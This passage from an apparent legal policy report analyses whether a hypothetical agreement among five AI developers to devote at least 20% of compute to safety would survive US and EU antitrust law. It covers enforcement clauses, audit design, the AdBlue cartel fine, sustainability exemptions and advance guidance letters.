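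This creates a practical problem for a safety floor, because expulsion deters a developer only if the developer values the benefit it would lose, while a court is more tolerant if the expelled firm can do without the benefit. Pacific's lost rebate was about 0.13% of its sales, and a loss that small would hardly persuade an AI company to change how it uses its chips. The developers would need to offer a benefit that is valuable but replaceable. In the earlier shared-research example, each member gained a net $2 million. The threat of losing that gain would deter a member that could save $1 million by cheating, but not one that could save $10 million.

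### The running example, clause by clause

Suppose the five developers use every available method of enforcement. Besides the audit, the penalty and the loss of shared testing, they publish the results, issue certificates and persuade cloud and chip companies not to serve any developer that falls short. The ratings below are rough judgments that assume a court would apply the rule of reason to the 20% minimum.

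| Clause | Legal theory against it | Risk | Less risky version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Rivals limit how they compete | Low as advice, moderate as a duty | A recommendation that each firm may ignore |
| Outside audit | Rivals learn each other's plans and can police a cap | Low to moderate | Separate contracts with an auditor that reports only pass or fail |
| Certification | Members deny a safe competitor a label that buyers want | Low to moderate | Open to non-members, with independent judges and an appeal |
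| Disclosure of results | Detailed figures help rivals coordinate | Low for pass or fail, high for current compute figures | An annual public result, some months late |
| Financial penalty | Rivals punish each other for competing | High | No fine, only loss of the certificate |
| Loss of shared testing | Group boycott | Moderate, but high if the firm has no substitute | Exclusion only for breaking rules that the testing needs |
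| Refusal by cloud or chip suppliers | Group boycott that cuts off an essential input | Very high, with a serious chance of the per se rule | Each supplier sets its own policy without consulting others |

The certificate creates legal risk mainly because it depends on how much a developer spends. A small company might build on published safety research to make equally safe models with less compute. It could then complain, as Hydrolevel did, that its competitors had used a safety rule to keep out a different design. The developers could reduce this risk by offering the certificate to any company that either meets the percentage or passes an agreed set of safety tests.

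The fine is dangerous because it can work like a tax on capabilities research. Under a 20% minimum, a company needs one unit of safety compute for every four units of capabilities research. If the fine is $10 million for each missing unit of safety compute, a company already below the minimum pays an extra $2.5 million for every unit it adds to capabilities research. A fixed fine would avoid this effect, but competitors would still be punishing a firm for how it chose to compete. Paying the fines to the other members would be worse still, because they would then profit from finding violations.

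Excluding a company from shared testing may make its models less safe, which would weaken any argument that the rule protects the public. The developers could keep sending urgent warnings to everyone and expel a member only for withholding its own test results, leaking other members' results or failing to contribute its share of the testing compute. The program needs those rules to work, but it could run well even if a member spent only 10% of its other research compute on safety.

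The developers should drop the supplier boycott clause first. In *Northwest*, the U.S. Supreme Court described how the New York Stock Exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a broker outside the exchange. The exchange was so dominant that this would have been a per se violation unless securities law protected it. An AI developer that lost its chips or cloud service would be in at least as bad a position as that broker. The boycott would be even harder to defend if a cloud company that also builds frontier models, such as Google, joined it, because that company would be cutting off its own competitor.

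A cloud company may decide on its own not to serve uncertified developers. But if several cloud companies adopted that policy after the five developers sent them all the same request, a plaintiff could cite *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the cinema chain's letter, as grounds for inferring an agreement.

### Keeping sensitive data from rivals

An auditor must see detailed compute records that competitors should not see, even if it reports only whether each company passed. Each developer should therefore hire the auditor under a separate contract and keep these records on its own systems, where the auditor can inspect them. The auditor's staff should not advise a competitor during the audit or for some time afterwards.

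A developer can use an average to learn about the others' spending. Suppose the auditor announces that the five developers spent an average of 23% on safety. A developer that spent 20% can calculate that the other four averaged 23.75%. If the agreement had only two members, each could calculate the other's exact share.

Competitors can infer from a failed audit alone that a company has probably put more of its compute into capabilities. The auditor could give the company a few months to correct the shortfall before reporting it, although this would also somewhat weaken the deterrent against cheating. People with no financial tie to any member should settle disputes over what counts as safety research, and at least two of them should sign each ruling. The auditor could publish the rulings without naming the company, so that everyone uses the same definition.

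*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) takes a similar practical approach to fourteen forms of AI cooperation under EU law, and argues that careful structuring should avoid serious concerns. In the United States, careful structuring can keep an audit from passing commercial secrets between developers. But if the agreed minimum standard is itself an unlawful restraint, auditing it confidentially does not make it lawful, because the same audit would also make a cartel more reliable.

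### Could the developers enforce the agreement in court?

The first company to challenge the floor might be one that agreed to it. Suppose a developer falls short of the floor and refuses to pay the $50 million fine it owes. If the other four sue, the developer can argue that the agreement violates Section 1, even though it signed the agreement and benefited while its rivals complied.

*Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982) supports that defence. Kaiser had promised to pay into a miners' union's health and retirement funds whenever it bought coal from a producer that had not contributed to them. It bought such coal but did not pay, and when the funds' trustees sued, it argued that the promise violated antitrust and labour law. The trustees replied that paying into a welfare fund is harmless and that the contract had expired.

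The Supreme Court held that Kaiser could argue in its defence that its promise to pay was unlawful, even though the contract had expired. The payments depended on how much coal Kaiser bought from producers that the agreement disfavoured, so if that penalty was unlawful, ordering Kaiser to pay would enforce what the law prohibited. The Court did not decide whether the promise was unlawful. A fine for using too little compute on safety would raise the same problem, because the payment would depend on the conduct that the agreement restricts.

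Some related promises would still be enforceable. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions he had bought at a fair price, although he and the seller had also agreed to keep onions off the market. A court would not enforce the promise to withhold onions. By the same logic, an auditor could probably collect its fee for completed work, even if the floor it audited was unlawful.

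The doubt about enforcement makes the fine a weaker deterrent. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm gained 1 by cheating and paid a fine of 2. If *q* is the probability that a court would enforce the fine, the expected fine is 2*q*, which deters cheating only if *q* is more than 50%. A fine of 4 would deter cheating at any probability above 25%, but it would give the firm more reason to fight the fine and make the agreement look more coercive.

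The developers could avoid having to sue by paying deposits in advance to an independent agent, who would keep the money of any firm that fell short. That firm would then have to sue to get its deposit back. But the arrangement would be no more lawful than a fine, and it would be strong evidence of an agreement. The developers would benefit more from drafting the contract so that the audits and the testing program continue if a court strikes down the penalty. The coal agreement had a provision of this kind, which let the union demand negotiations over a replacement for the disputed clause.

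### How much enforcement survives

The developers could probably keep a recommended minimum, an independent audit and a public certificate. They could probably also keep exclusion from shared testing as a penalty for breaking the rules that the testing needs. Each company would remain free to spend less than 20% on safety, but it would lose the certificate if it did.

That loss could be a real penalty. In the pricing example given earlier, a developer that gave up a reliable safety label would save $6 a month per subscriber but have to charge $10 less, leaving it $4 worse off even without a fine. Insurers could add to the pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that when the steel producers packed the vote on plastic conduit, many insurers would not cover buildings that failed to comply with the electrical code. An AI safety certificate could have a similar effect if hospitals, banks and insurers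 each decided to require it, though a court would then look more carefully at who controlled the certificate.

This kind of enforcement works only for dangers that customers or their insurers will pay to avoid, so it would do little to prevent harm to bystanders. To enforce a minimum safety standard against such harm, the developers would need substantial fines or control over access to chips, and a private agreement that included either would carry the greatest legal risk.

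## European competition law and the exemption for sustainability agreements

The five developers in the running example would all have customers in Europe, so their floor must also comply with Article 101. European authorities can count some benefits that an American court would ignore, including part of the benefit to the wider public. But they have punished competitors for an agreement that concerned only technology and set no limit on prices or sales.

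### Object and effect

According to Hua and Belfield, typical restrictions by object are price fixing, limits on output and payments to a competitor to delay a product. An authority can condemn these without proving their effects. For other agreements, it has to show that competition has suffered or probably will. It considers how powerful the firms are, how much of the market they cover, how much freedom they have given up, and whether the agreement noticeably raises prices or reduces output, variety, quality or innovation.

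An agreement with a good aim can still fall into the stricter category, restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors had agreed to pay some competitors to leave the business, to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. They wanted to rescue an industry with far too much capacity, but the Court of Justice still found a restriction by object. A coordinated pause in AI development is open to the same objection, and Article 101(1) lists limits on technical development alongside limits on production.

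An agreement can also be unlawful before anyone acts on it. Hua and Belfield discuss OpenAI's "Assist Clause", a 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. European law covers partial and conditional agreements, so a rival could enter an agreement by accepting the promise, even though the promise might not take effect for years.

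### The carmakers' small tanks

Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. On June 25, 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks in Europe, which for most manufacturers meant 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 kilometres. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of the official summary, they had a legitimate reason, since a smaller tank makes a car lighter, which reduces its fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions.

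The companies knew that using more fluid would clean the exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions. They signalled to each other that none of them would aim for this, and exchanged figures on tank sizes, ranges and fluid consumption. The contacts continued until October 2014.

Meeting the legal minimum was no defence, because the carmakers could have competed to exceed it. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the emission standards, according to its press release, reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*. Customers had lost the chance to choose between manufacturers based on cleaner exhaust or less frequent refills. In its first cartel decision based solely on a limit to technical development, the Commission found a restriction by object.

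It also made no difference that the companies never fitted uniform tanks. The tanks they fitted were much larger than the ones they had discussed, and BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that BMW installed two-tank systems in most of its vehicles. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the firms never carry it out.

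The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, a total of €875 million. It started with 16% of each company's relevant sales in 2013, multiplied this by the 5.27 years of the violation, and added another 16% as a deterrent, which came to almost exactly one year's sales. It then deducted 20% because the case was new and 10% because the companies settled, so BMW paid about 72% of a year's relevant sales. By the same formula, an unlawful AI agreement that lasted one year would cost each developer 32% of its relevant European sales, before any reduction.

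Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as a violation for the first time and creating legal uncertainty, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel in 2015. AI developers with doubts about their own agreement would have a similar reason to report it first.

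### A floor and a ceiling

The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the carmakers, also lists joint work that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The list includes a shared software platform for dosing the fluid, which each company adapted to its own cars. It also includes joint specifications for parts, because these set minimum quality requirements and left each company free to demand more. The companies could share anonymous, combined figures on future demand for the fluid. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, as long as they did not use the talks to coordinate what they sold.

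The letter does not bind the Commission, but its reasoning favours a safety floor. The carmakers had agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required, which limited their effort, while developers would agree to a minimum. But a floor of 20% of compute for safety also caps everything else at 80%. The department repeatedly relied on the lack of any apparent effect on how well the exhaust systems worked. Developers could claim a similar lack of effect on capabilities only if they bought more chips or took the compute from customers.

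An agreed minimum could also become a cap on safety. If each developer told the others that it intended to stop at exactly 20%, they would repeat what the carmakers did. An auditor that circulated each firm's exact share would make this easier, because each firm could see which others exceeded the minimum and by how much.

Developers must also remain free to advertise their safety work. In April 2025, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over a cartel on the recycling of old vehicles. The carmakers had agreed, among other things, not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. The association organised meetings and contacts between them, according to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2025) reports that the UK authority imposed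 more than £77 million in parallel fines. An AI standards body whose members agreed not to compare their safety records in public would risk similar fines.

### Rules that serve a public aim

The Court of Justice has sometimes held that a rule falls outside Article 101(1) because it serves a public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the ban could limit production and technical development, but upheld it because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules that had led to their suspension. The Court held that competition law applied to the rules, but that they were inherent in fair sport and the swimmers had not shown them to be excessive.

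A standards body for AI could usefully cite the second case, which concerned anti-doping rules. An athlete who refuses drugs while others take them may lose, so each has a reason to take them even if all would prefer a clean race. Developers describe the pressure to cut safety work in a similar way. Hua and Belfield note that the Dutch bar's rule had a public-law character, which an agreement between companies lacks. But the anti-doping rules came from private sporting bodies, so that difference may not be decisive.

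The Court expects proof that a safety rule works. In *API* (2014), a body composed mainly of industry representatives set minimum operating costs, and Italian hauliers could not charge less than these. The government defended the minimum as a road safety measure. The Court saw no demonstrated link between the minimum costs and safer roads, and pointed to more direct measures, such as vehicle inspections and limits on working hours. A minimum share of compute has a similar weakness, since it measures spending rather than safety.

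*European Superleague Company* (2023) further limited when parties can rely on *Wouters*. Football's governing bodies had required new club competitions to get their permission, without clear and objective criteria for granting it. The Court held that a restriction by object cannot rely on *Wouters* and needs an exemption under Article 101(3). It also said the earlier cases mainly concerned associations that regulate a profession or sport for ethical reasons. A coordinated pause therefore probably cannot rely on *Wouters*. An open standards body could still try to use it to defend a modest minimum standard, but five competitors with a private contract would be unwise to depend on it.

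### Does AI safety count as sustainability?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) devote a chapter to sustainability agreements between competitors. The Commission had included a chapter on environmental agreements in 2001 but dropped the subject in 2010, according to *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023). The new chapter defines sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without preventing future generations from meeting their own needs. Its examples include reducing pollution, upholding human rights, paying living wages, improving animal welfare, and fostering "resilient infrastructure and innovation".

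The list does not mention AI safety, but it is explicitly not exhaustive. A safety floor that made attacks on hospitals or power grids less likely would protect infrastructure, and one that prevented a catastrophe would protect future generations. The Commission's economic reasoning also fits AI safety. It says that producers and consumers may ignore the harm their choices do to others, and that competitors can help to correct this where public policy has not.

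The definition can also be read more narrowly, because it starts from the use of resources and the chapter supports the EU's environmental programme. If reducing any serious danger counted as sustainability, a cartel of drug companies or aircraft makers could claim the same treatment. Innovation is also one of the Commission's listed objectives, and slowing AI development would work against it. A minimum safety standard aimed at a specific danger, such as attacks on infrastructure, therefore has a stronger case for counting as a sustainability agreement than a general promise to make AI safe.

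Calling an agreement a sustainability agreement matters less than much of the debate suggests, because such agreements are not a separate legal category and the four conditions of Article 101(3) apply to any agreement. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept its traditional approach while considering broader kinds of benefit. The label would help mainly in two ways. It would make the Commission's safe harbor for sustainability standards available, and clear evidence of a sustainability aim can create enough doubt about whether an agreement restricts competition by object that the authority has to examine its effects. The Commission does not accept that doubt if the agreement disguises a limit on output or innovation.

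### The safe harbor for standards

The Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls this a useful "soft safe harbour" and stresses that a standard can qualify even if it requires participating firms to meet a minimum. If AI safety counts as sustainability, the running example would fare as follows.

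| Condition | The 20% floor |
|---|---|
| The process is transparent and open to all interested competitors | Fails if the five developers write the rules among themselves |
| Firms that stay out have no obligation to comply, direct or indirect | Passes, unless members press chip or cloud companies to refuse outsiders |
| Participants remain free to apply a higher standard | Passes, because 20% is a minimum |
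| Participants exchange no sensitive information beyond what the standard needs | Passes if the auditor reports only whether each firm complied |
| Other firms can adopt the standard later and use its label on equal terms | Fails if the certificate is for the five alone |
| The standard causes no significant price rise or loss of quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market | Doubtful, because five leading developers would probably exceed the market share limit |

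The developers could fix most of these problems by opening the safety floor to other companies. The last condition is harder to meet because, as Conventus Law points out, a standard that includes more of an industry brings larger benefits but is also likely to cover more than 20% of the market. The developers would then have to show that the floor had no significant effect on price or quality.

One of the Commission's hypothetical examples suggests how small the effect on price must be. Clothing brands and shops with 85% of EU sales agree to buy only from producers that respect a minimum wage. The agreement raises the brands' and shops' prices by at most 2%, and the Commission considers it outside Article 101(1). The company in the earlier sample disclosure could preserve its capabilities research only by buying about 12% more compute in total. If compute made up half of its costs and it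 passed the full increase on to customers, its prices would rise by about 6%. Taking the compute from customers would reduce the quality of its service more severely.

A standard outside the safe harbor can be lawful, but the developers must assess its effects individually, including whether customers can still buy from firms that have not joined. A coordinated pause cannot use the safe harbor, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned.

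European law is more favorable to monitoring than the American cases on private enforcement. The Commission says that a system for checking compliance makes a standard more likely to achieve its aim, and treats such a system as evidence that the aim is genuine. It also accepts that firms will lose the label if they stop complying. The developers' audit and certificate would therefore help their case in Europe. But putting direct pressure on outsiders to withdraw products that fall short of the standard would be a restriction by object.

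### Proving the benefit and the need for the floor

If the floor restricts competition, the developers must satisfy all four conditions of Article 101(3). Hua and Belfield compare this test to the American rule of reason, but under Article 101(3) the developers can rely on technical progress and better products without arguing that the agreement makes the market more competitive. However, they bear the burden of proving that all four conditions are met.

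The developers would first have to show an objective benefit. In the Commission's example, companies that claim their agreement reduces water pollution must explain how it does so and estimate by how much. The developers could meet that standard with a record of the weaknesses that their joint testing program found and they repaired. Hua and Belfield say firms are most likely to produce such gains by combining different skills, which the program would do.

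The European Commission requires benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable", so it would probably not accept estimates like Gan's, which depend heavily on their starting assumption. The developers would again need evidence that firms which spent more on safety had fewer serious failures.

They must then show that the restriction is indispensable, meaning that no less restrictive arrangement would be practical and achieve the same benefit. The Commission generally expects each company to make its own choices and customers to reward the good ones. But it accepts that companies may need to cooperate if buyers can't judge a product's long-term benefits, or if the first company to improve would bear costs that its rivals could avoid. Developers in Europe can therefore argue openly that competition pushes them to neglect safety, whereas the American engineers who made that argument were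 in effect admitting that their agreement was illegal.

Existing regulation weakens the argument for an exemption. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Competitors can't claim that they need an agreement to obey a law that already binds each of them. They could still agree to do substantially more than the law requires, or to reach its goal faster or at lower cost. The Act does not specify how much compute a developer must devote to safety, which leaves some room for an agreement on a minimum.

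The developers would also have to explain why a voluntary label was not enough. Their best answer is that customers would not pay for safety that mainly protects other people. But if that is true, the "fair share" condition is harder to meet.

### A fair share for subscribers

In the Commission's view, consumers receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits only if buyers of the affected products are, as a group, no worse off. Benefits to other people, however large, cannot make up for a loss to these buyers.

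The Commission counts three kinds of benefit to buyers:

- **Using the product.** A subscriber gets a model that is less likely to leak private data or delete files.
- **Valuing its effect on others.** Some people pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood because they want to save forests. Subscribers might likewise pay more for AI that is less likely to harm strangers.
- **Sharing in a collective benefit.** Drivers who must buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. Subscribers would share in the public's protection from an AI-designed pathogen.

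In the earlier example, the floor costs subscribers $100 million a year, saves them $60 million in expected harm and saves everyone else $900 million. If there are 10 million subscribers, each loses $10 and gains $6. In Europe, the developers could also try to show that subscribers would pay an average of $4 a year to protect other people. If they could, the gains would equal the losses, and the floor would meet the condition.

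Four dollars seems modest, but the developers would need good evidence that subscribers would pay it. The Commission warns that people's survey answers may not match what they buy, and that companies should not project their own preferences onto consumers. A survey would therefore have to explain the risk fairly, which is difficult when experts' estimates of it differ by large factors.

The Commission accepts collective benefits if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit or form part of that group, and it counts only the buyers' share. In its examples, drivers benefit from cleaner air, but European shoppers do not share the benefit when the cotton for their shirts is grown with less water and fertiliser in a distant country. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI would threaten AI subscribers along with everyone else, so preventing one would resemble the clean air example.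 Preventing an attack on a foreign hospital would be closer to the cotton example.

For the worst dangers, the subscribers' own share of the benefit could be large enough to meet the condition. Suppose a floor reduced the yearly risk of a disaster that would kill everyone by 1 in 10,000. If a life is valued at €3 million, each subscriber would gain €300 a year, more than the €240 cost of a €20 monthly subscription. If the reduction were only 1 in a million, the gain would be €3. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the risk reduction, which nobody can measure well.

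The Commission finds reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations particularly valuable as evidence, so developers would need more than their own forecasts. If no data allow a numerical estimate, developers can use other evidence of a clear and more than marginal benefit to buyers. They must also discount later benefits, while subscribers would bear some of the costs immediately.

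### Washing machines and chickens

The most encouraging European precedent for an agreed minimum standard is *CECED* (1999). Manufacturers that together held almost the whole European market for washing machines agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient ones. The European Commission exempted the agreement, although it removed some cheaper models and could raise prices. The Commission expected typical buyers to recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the increase in purchase costs.

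Dutch supermarkets, farmers and poultry processors had less success with their "Chicken of Tomorrow" plan, a minimum standard for all chicken meat in Dutch supermarkets that required slower-growing birds and more space for each. The Dutch competition authority estimated that consumers were willing to pay €0.82 more per kilo for the improvements, mostly for the birds' welfare, but that the standard would cost them €1.46 more per kilo. In 2015 the authority concluded that the plan did not meet the conditions for an exemption.

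A safety floor resembles the chicken plan more than the washing machine agreement, because subscribers would not notice an AI accident that was prevented, whereas owners of an efficient washing machine see a lower electricity bill. The Dutch authority found that by 2020 the supermarkets had each adopted standards that went beyond the chicken plan. This weakens the claim that an agreement was necessary and supports economists who doubt that competitors need sustainability exemptions. AI safety may be harder to improve without an agreement, because AI customers do not yet have a label like the ones shoppers use to compare chickens.

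### How much competition must remain

The fourth condition forbids an agreement that lets its members eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. It is the easiest of the four for the 20% floor to meet. Even an agreement that covers an entire industry can satisfy it if the firms still compete strongly on at least one important feature, such as price. The five developers would still compete on their models' capabilities, speed and price.

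A short pause could meet this condition too. The Commission says firms may eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. Its example is a temporary limit on one unsustainable version of a product while the firms introduce a better one. A pause on models that failed a particular safety test fits that description fairly well, but a general halt to frontier training does not, because months without research could affect which company led the market for years.

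A pause would also have to meet the other conditions. Developers could more easily show a benefit to subscribers if they paused to fix a known danger and then resumed work. If they agreed to move more slowly, the subscribers' loss would be clear and the benefit would depend on estimates of a distant risk.

### Other national approaches

The Dutch competition authority considered a broader exemption than the EU's. In draft guidance, it proposed that buyers need not be fully compensated if an agreement prevented enough environmental damage. After the Commission adopted its 2023 guidelines, the authority announced that it would align its own guidance with them, according to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*.

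Austria amended its cartel law, which since September 2021 has treated consumers as receiving a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute substantially to an environmentally sustainable or climate-neutral economy. This removes the need to compensate buyers, but the wording plainly doesn't cover AI safety. Austria also cannot exempt companies from Article 101, which applies whenever an agreement may affect trade between EU countries, as an agreement among the leading AI developers almost certainly would.

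The United Kingdom has a more permissive rule for climate change agreements. Under its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), the Competition and Markets Authority counts the climate benefits to all UK consumers, including those who do not buy the product. It cites the exceptional scale and urgency of climate change as the reason. For other environmental agreements, it counts the benefits to consumers of the affected products. The guidance does not cover wider social aims.

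AI developers could argue that a catastrophe from AI is also exceptional and urgent. If the UK authority agreed, and everyone the floor protected lived in the UK, it could weigh the full $960 million of benefits in the earlier example against the subscribers' $100 million loss. The floor would then easily meet the fair-share condition, without a survey or an estimate of the subscribers' own portion of the benefits. But the authority could not do this under its current guidance, which limits the special rule to climate change.

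Australia offers the broadest route to approval. Its competition authority can authorise otherwise unlawful conduct if the likely benefit to the public outweighs the harm. The public includes people who never buy the product, so safety from catastrophic AI could count as a benefit without being labelled as sustainability. In 2020, the authority authorised a battery recycling scheme with a levy on imports, even though the scheme required members to deal mainly with other members.

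An Australian applicant has to publish its proposal and answer objections from competitors and customers. In return, it gets legal protection from both the authority and private suits, normally for a limited time and sometimes with conditions. This is much stronger than guidance, and the public benefit is judged by an official body that can examine evidence before the conduct begins. But the protection would cover the five developers only under Australian competition law, so they would still need to establish whether their agreement is lawful in Europe and the United States.

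### Asking the Commission in advance

EU companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets Article 101(3), but they can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if their agreement raises a new or unresolved question. The Commission revised the procedure in 2022 and issued its first two letters under it in July 2025, according to CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*.

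One letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk Group. The company wanted port operators to jointly buy battery-electric vehicles for moving containers and to agree on minimum technical specifications for them (De Brauw, 2025). The operators hoped to lower costs, give suppliers a clearer idea of future demand, and make equipment from different suppliers work together. The Commission saw no concern under Article 101, provided the agreement included certain safeguards.

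The letter shows that the Commission will approve a joint minimum in advance, but the port operators asked for much less than AI developers would. They were setting requirements for equipment they bought and did not limit the services they sold. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement and automotive licensing negotiation group* (2025) notes that both approved projects were open and voluntary. A closed agreement on research budgets would be neither open nor voluntary, and would cover something the developers compete on directly.

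Developers could improve their chances by asking the Commission first about shared testing and a voluntary certificate, and then about a binding minimum. They would need a definite plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. They would also have to expect some publicity, since the Commission published a version of the port letter in September 2025 (MLex, *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan*, 2025).

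Getting a letter can also take too long. APM Terminals applied in December 2024 and waited about seven months for its letter, which is valid for five years and only in the European Economic Area, according to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications of port electric equipment*. That might be quick enough for a permanent minimum safety standard, but not for a pause after a dangerous test result. A letter also does not bind the courts, although it would make a later fine from the Commission unlikely if the developers had described their agreement honestly and kept to it.

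Informal encouragement from a government would give the developers even less protection. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies remain responsible for an unlawful agreement even if officials knew about it, encouraged it or made it easier. They escape liability if a public authority required them to enter the agreement. If a minister invited the five developers to agree on a floor, they would still bear most of the legal risk. A law that ordered each developer to meet the same floor would remove that risk.

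## Protection that existing US law and government involvement can give

American law already protects some cooperation between competitors. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is true of shared testing and warnings about attacks, but the 20% minimum in the running example is much harder to protect.

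| Route | What it offers | Whom it binds | Does it reach the 20% minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | A forecast of when the agencies will sue | No court, state or private plaintiff | No, and the general guidelines are gone |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | An answer about one company's or group's plan | Only the agency that gives it, and loosely | Only if the agency approves |
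| Research venture statute | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | All courts, including in state and private suits | Probably not |
| Standards statute | The same, for the standards body | All courts, but member companies stay exposed | Only as a voluntary standard |
| Cyber threat statute | An exemption for sharing threat information | All antitrust plaintiffs, while it is in force | No |
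| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence for following a government-sponsored plan | All antitrust plaintiffs | Yes, if the government approves it |
| Petitioning immunity | Freedom to ask for a law together | All antitrust plaintiffs | No, only the request |
| State action | Immunity for carrying out a state's policy | All plaintiffs under federal antitrust law | Only if a state adopts and supervises it |
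| Implied immunity | Priority for a federal regulator's rules | All plaintiffs under federal antitrust law | No, because no such regulator exists |

### What the antitrust agencies can promise

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which created a safety zone for collaborations with no more than 20% of any affected market. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the zone excluded agreements that were illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis. A coordinated pause would therefore have had trouble qualifying, even if the companies that agreed to it were very small.

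A separate zone for joint research had no market-share limit. According to ITIF, it applied if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do similar work. Five leading American developers might have cited their Chinese competitors to meet this test. The zone protected research that companies did together, so it would have been more useful for the joint testing program than for a promise about how each company divides its own compute. The guidelines did not cover standard setting.

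The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024. They said that the case law had changed, the analytical methods were out of date, the text did not cover technologies such as AI, and the safe harbors had no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that the safe harbors never claimed to change the law and only told businesses how the agencies would spend their time. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the guidelines gave developers little protection against private suits.

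By then the agencies had also dropped an older policy on exchanging information, but its conditions are still useful for designing an audit. According to ITIF, a third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to include data from at least five participants. No participant could account for more than 25% of a figure, and it had to be impossible to work out another participant's data. The five developers in the running example would just meet the minimum. A simple average would give each a weight of 20%, but an average weighted by compute would exceed the 25% limit if one company owned 30% of the total compute.

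On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department asked for comments on what the guidance should contain, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those that requested a section on AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had apparently not issued a replacement by early December.

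Officials have not sounded eager to protect a slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior US official was more open, saying in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

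Developers who do not want to wait for guidelines can ask the Justice Department or the FTC about their own plan, but neither agency answers hypothetical questions. The Department's *business review letters* state whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that the applicants have proposed but not begun. The FTC issues *advisory opinions*, mainly on new or important questions.

In a 2020 letter to Avanci, the Justice Department said that the company's plan to offer a single licence to many companies' 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition, partly because each patent owner could still license its patents separately. AI developers could include a similar safeguard in their testing program by leaving every member free to test its models elsewhere. This safeguard would not work for the 20% minimum, because the purpose of that rule is to stop members from choosing a lower figure.

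A favourable letter gives limited protection even against the agency that wrote it. The Justice Department reserves the right to sue later, although, according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case against an applicant that made full disclosure. The FTC can withdraw an opinion, but it will not pursue a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct when told to. An opinion from FTC staff gives less protection because it does not bind the commissioners.

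A business review letter from the Justice Department would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing for treble damages. It might persuade the judge that the agreement is lawful, and it would make a prosecution very unlikely. But requesting a letter would put the developers' plan on the public record, and if the department refused to approve the plan, plaintiffs could use that record to start drafting a complaint.

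### The research venture statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act binds private plaintiffs and states. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Mercatus Center cites it as evidence that Congress already favours the rule of reason for this kind of work.

Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. If the members also notify the two agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the earlier example, subscribers who proved a loss of $200 million would receive about that amount instead of $600 million. The members don't need approval, but the government publishes a notice that names them and describes the venture's purpose.

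The statute gives no immunity, so a plaintiff can still win, collect single damages and obtain an order ending the venture. Anything the members do outside the activities covered by their notification remains subject to treble damages.

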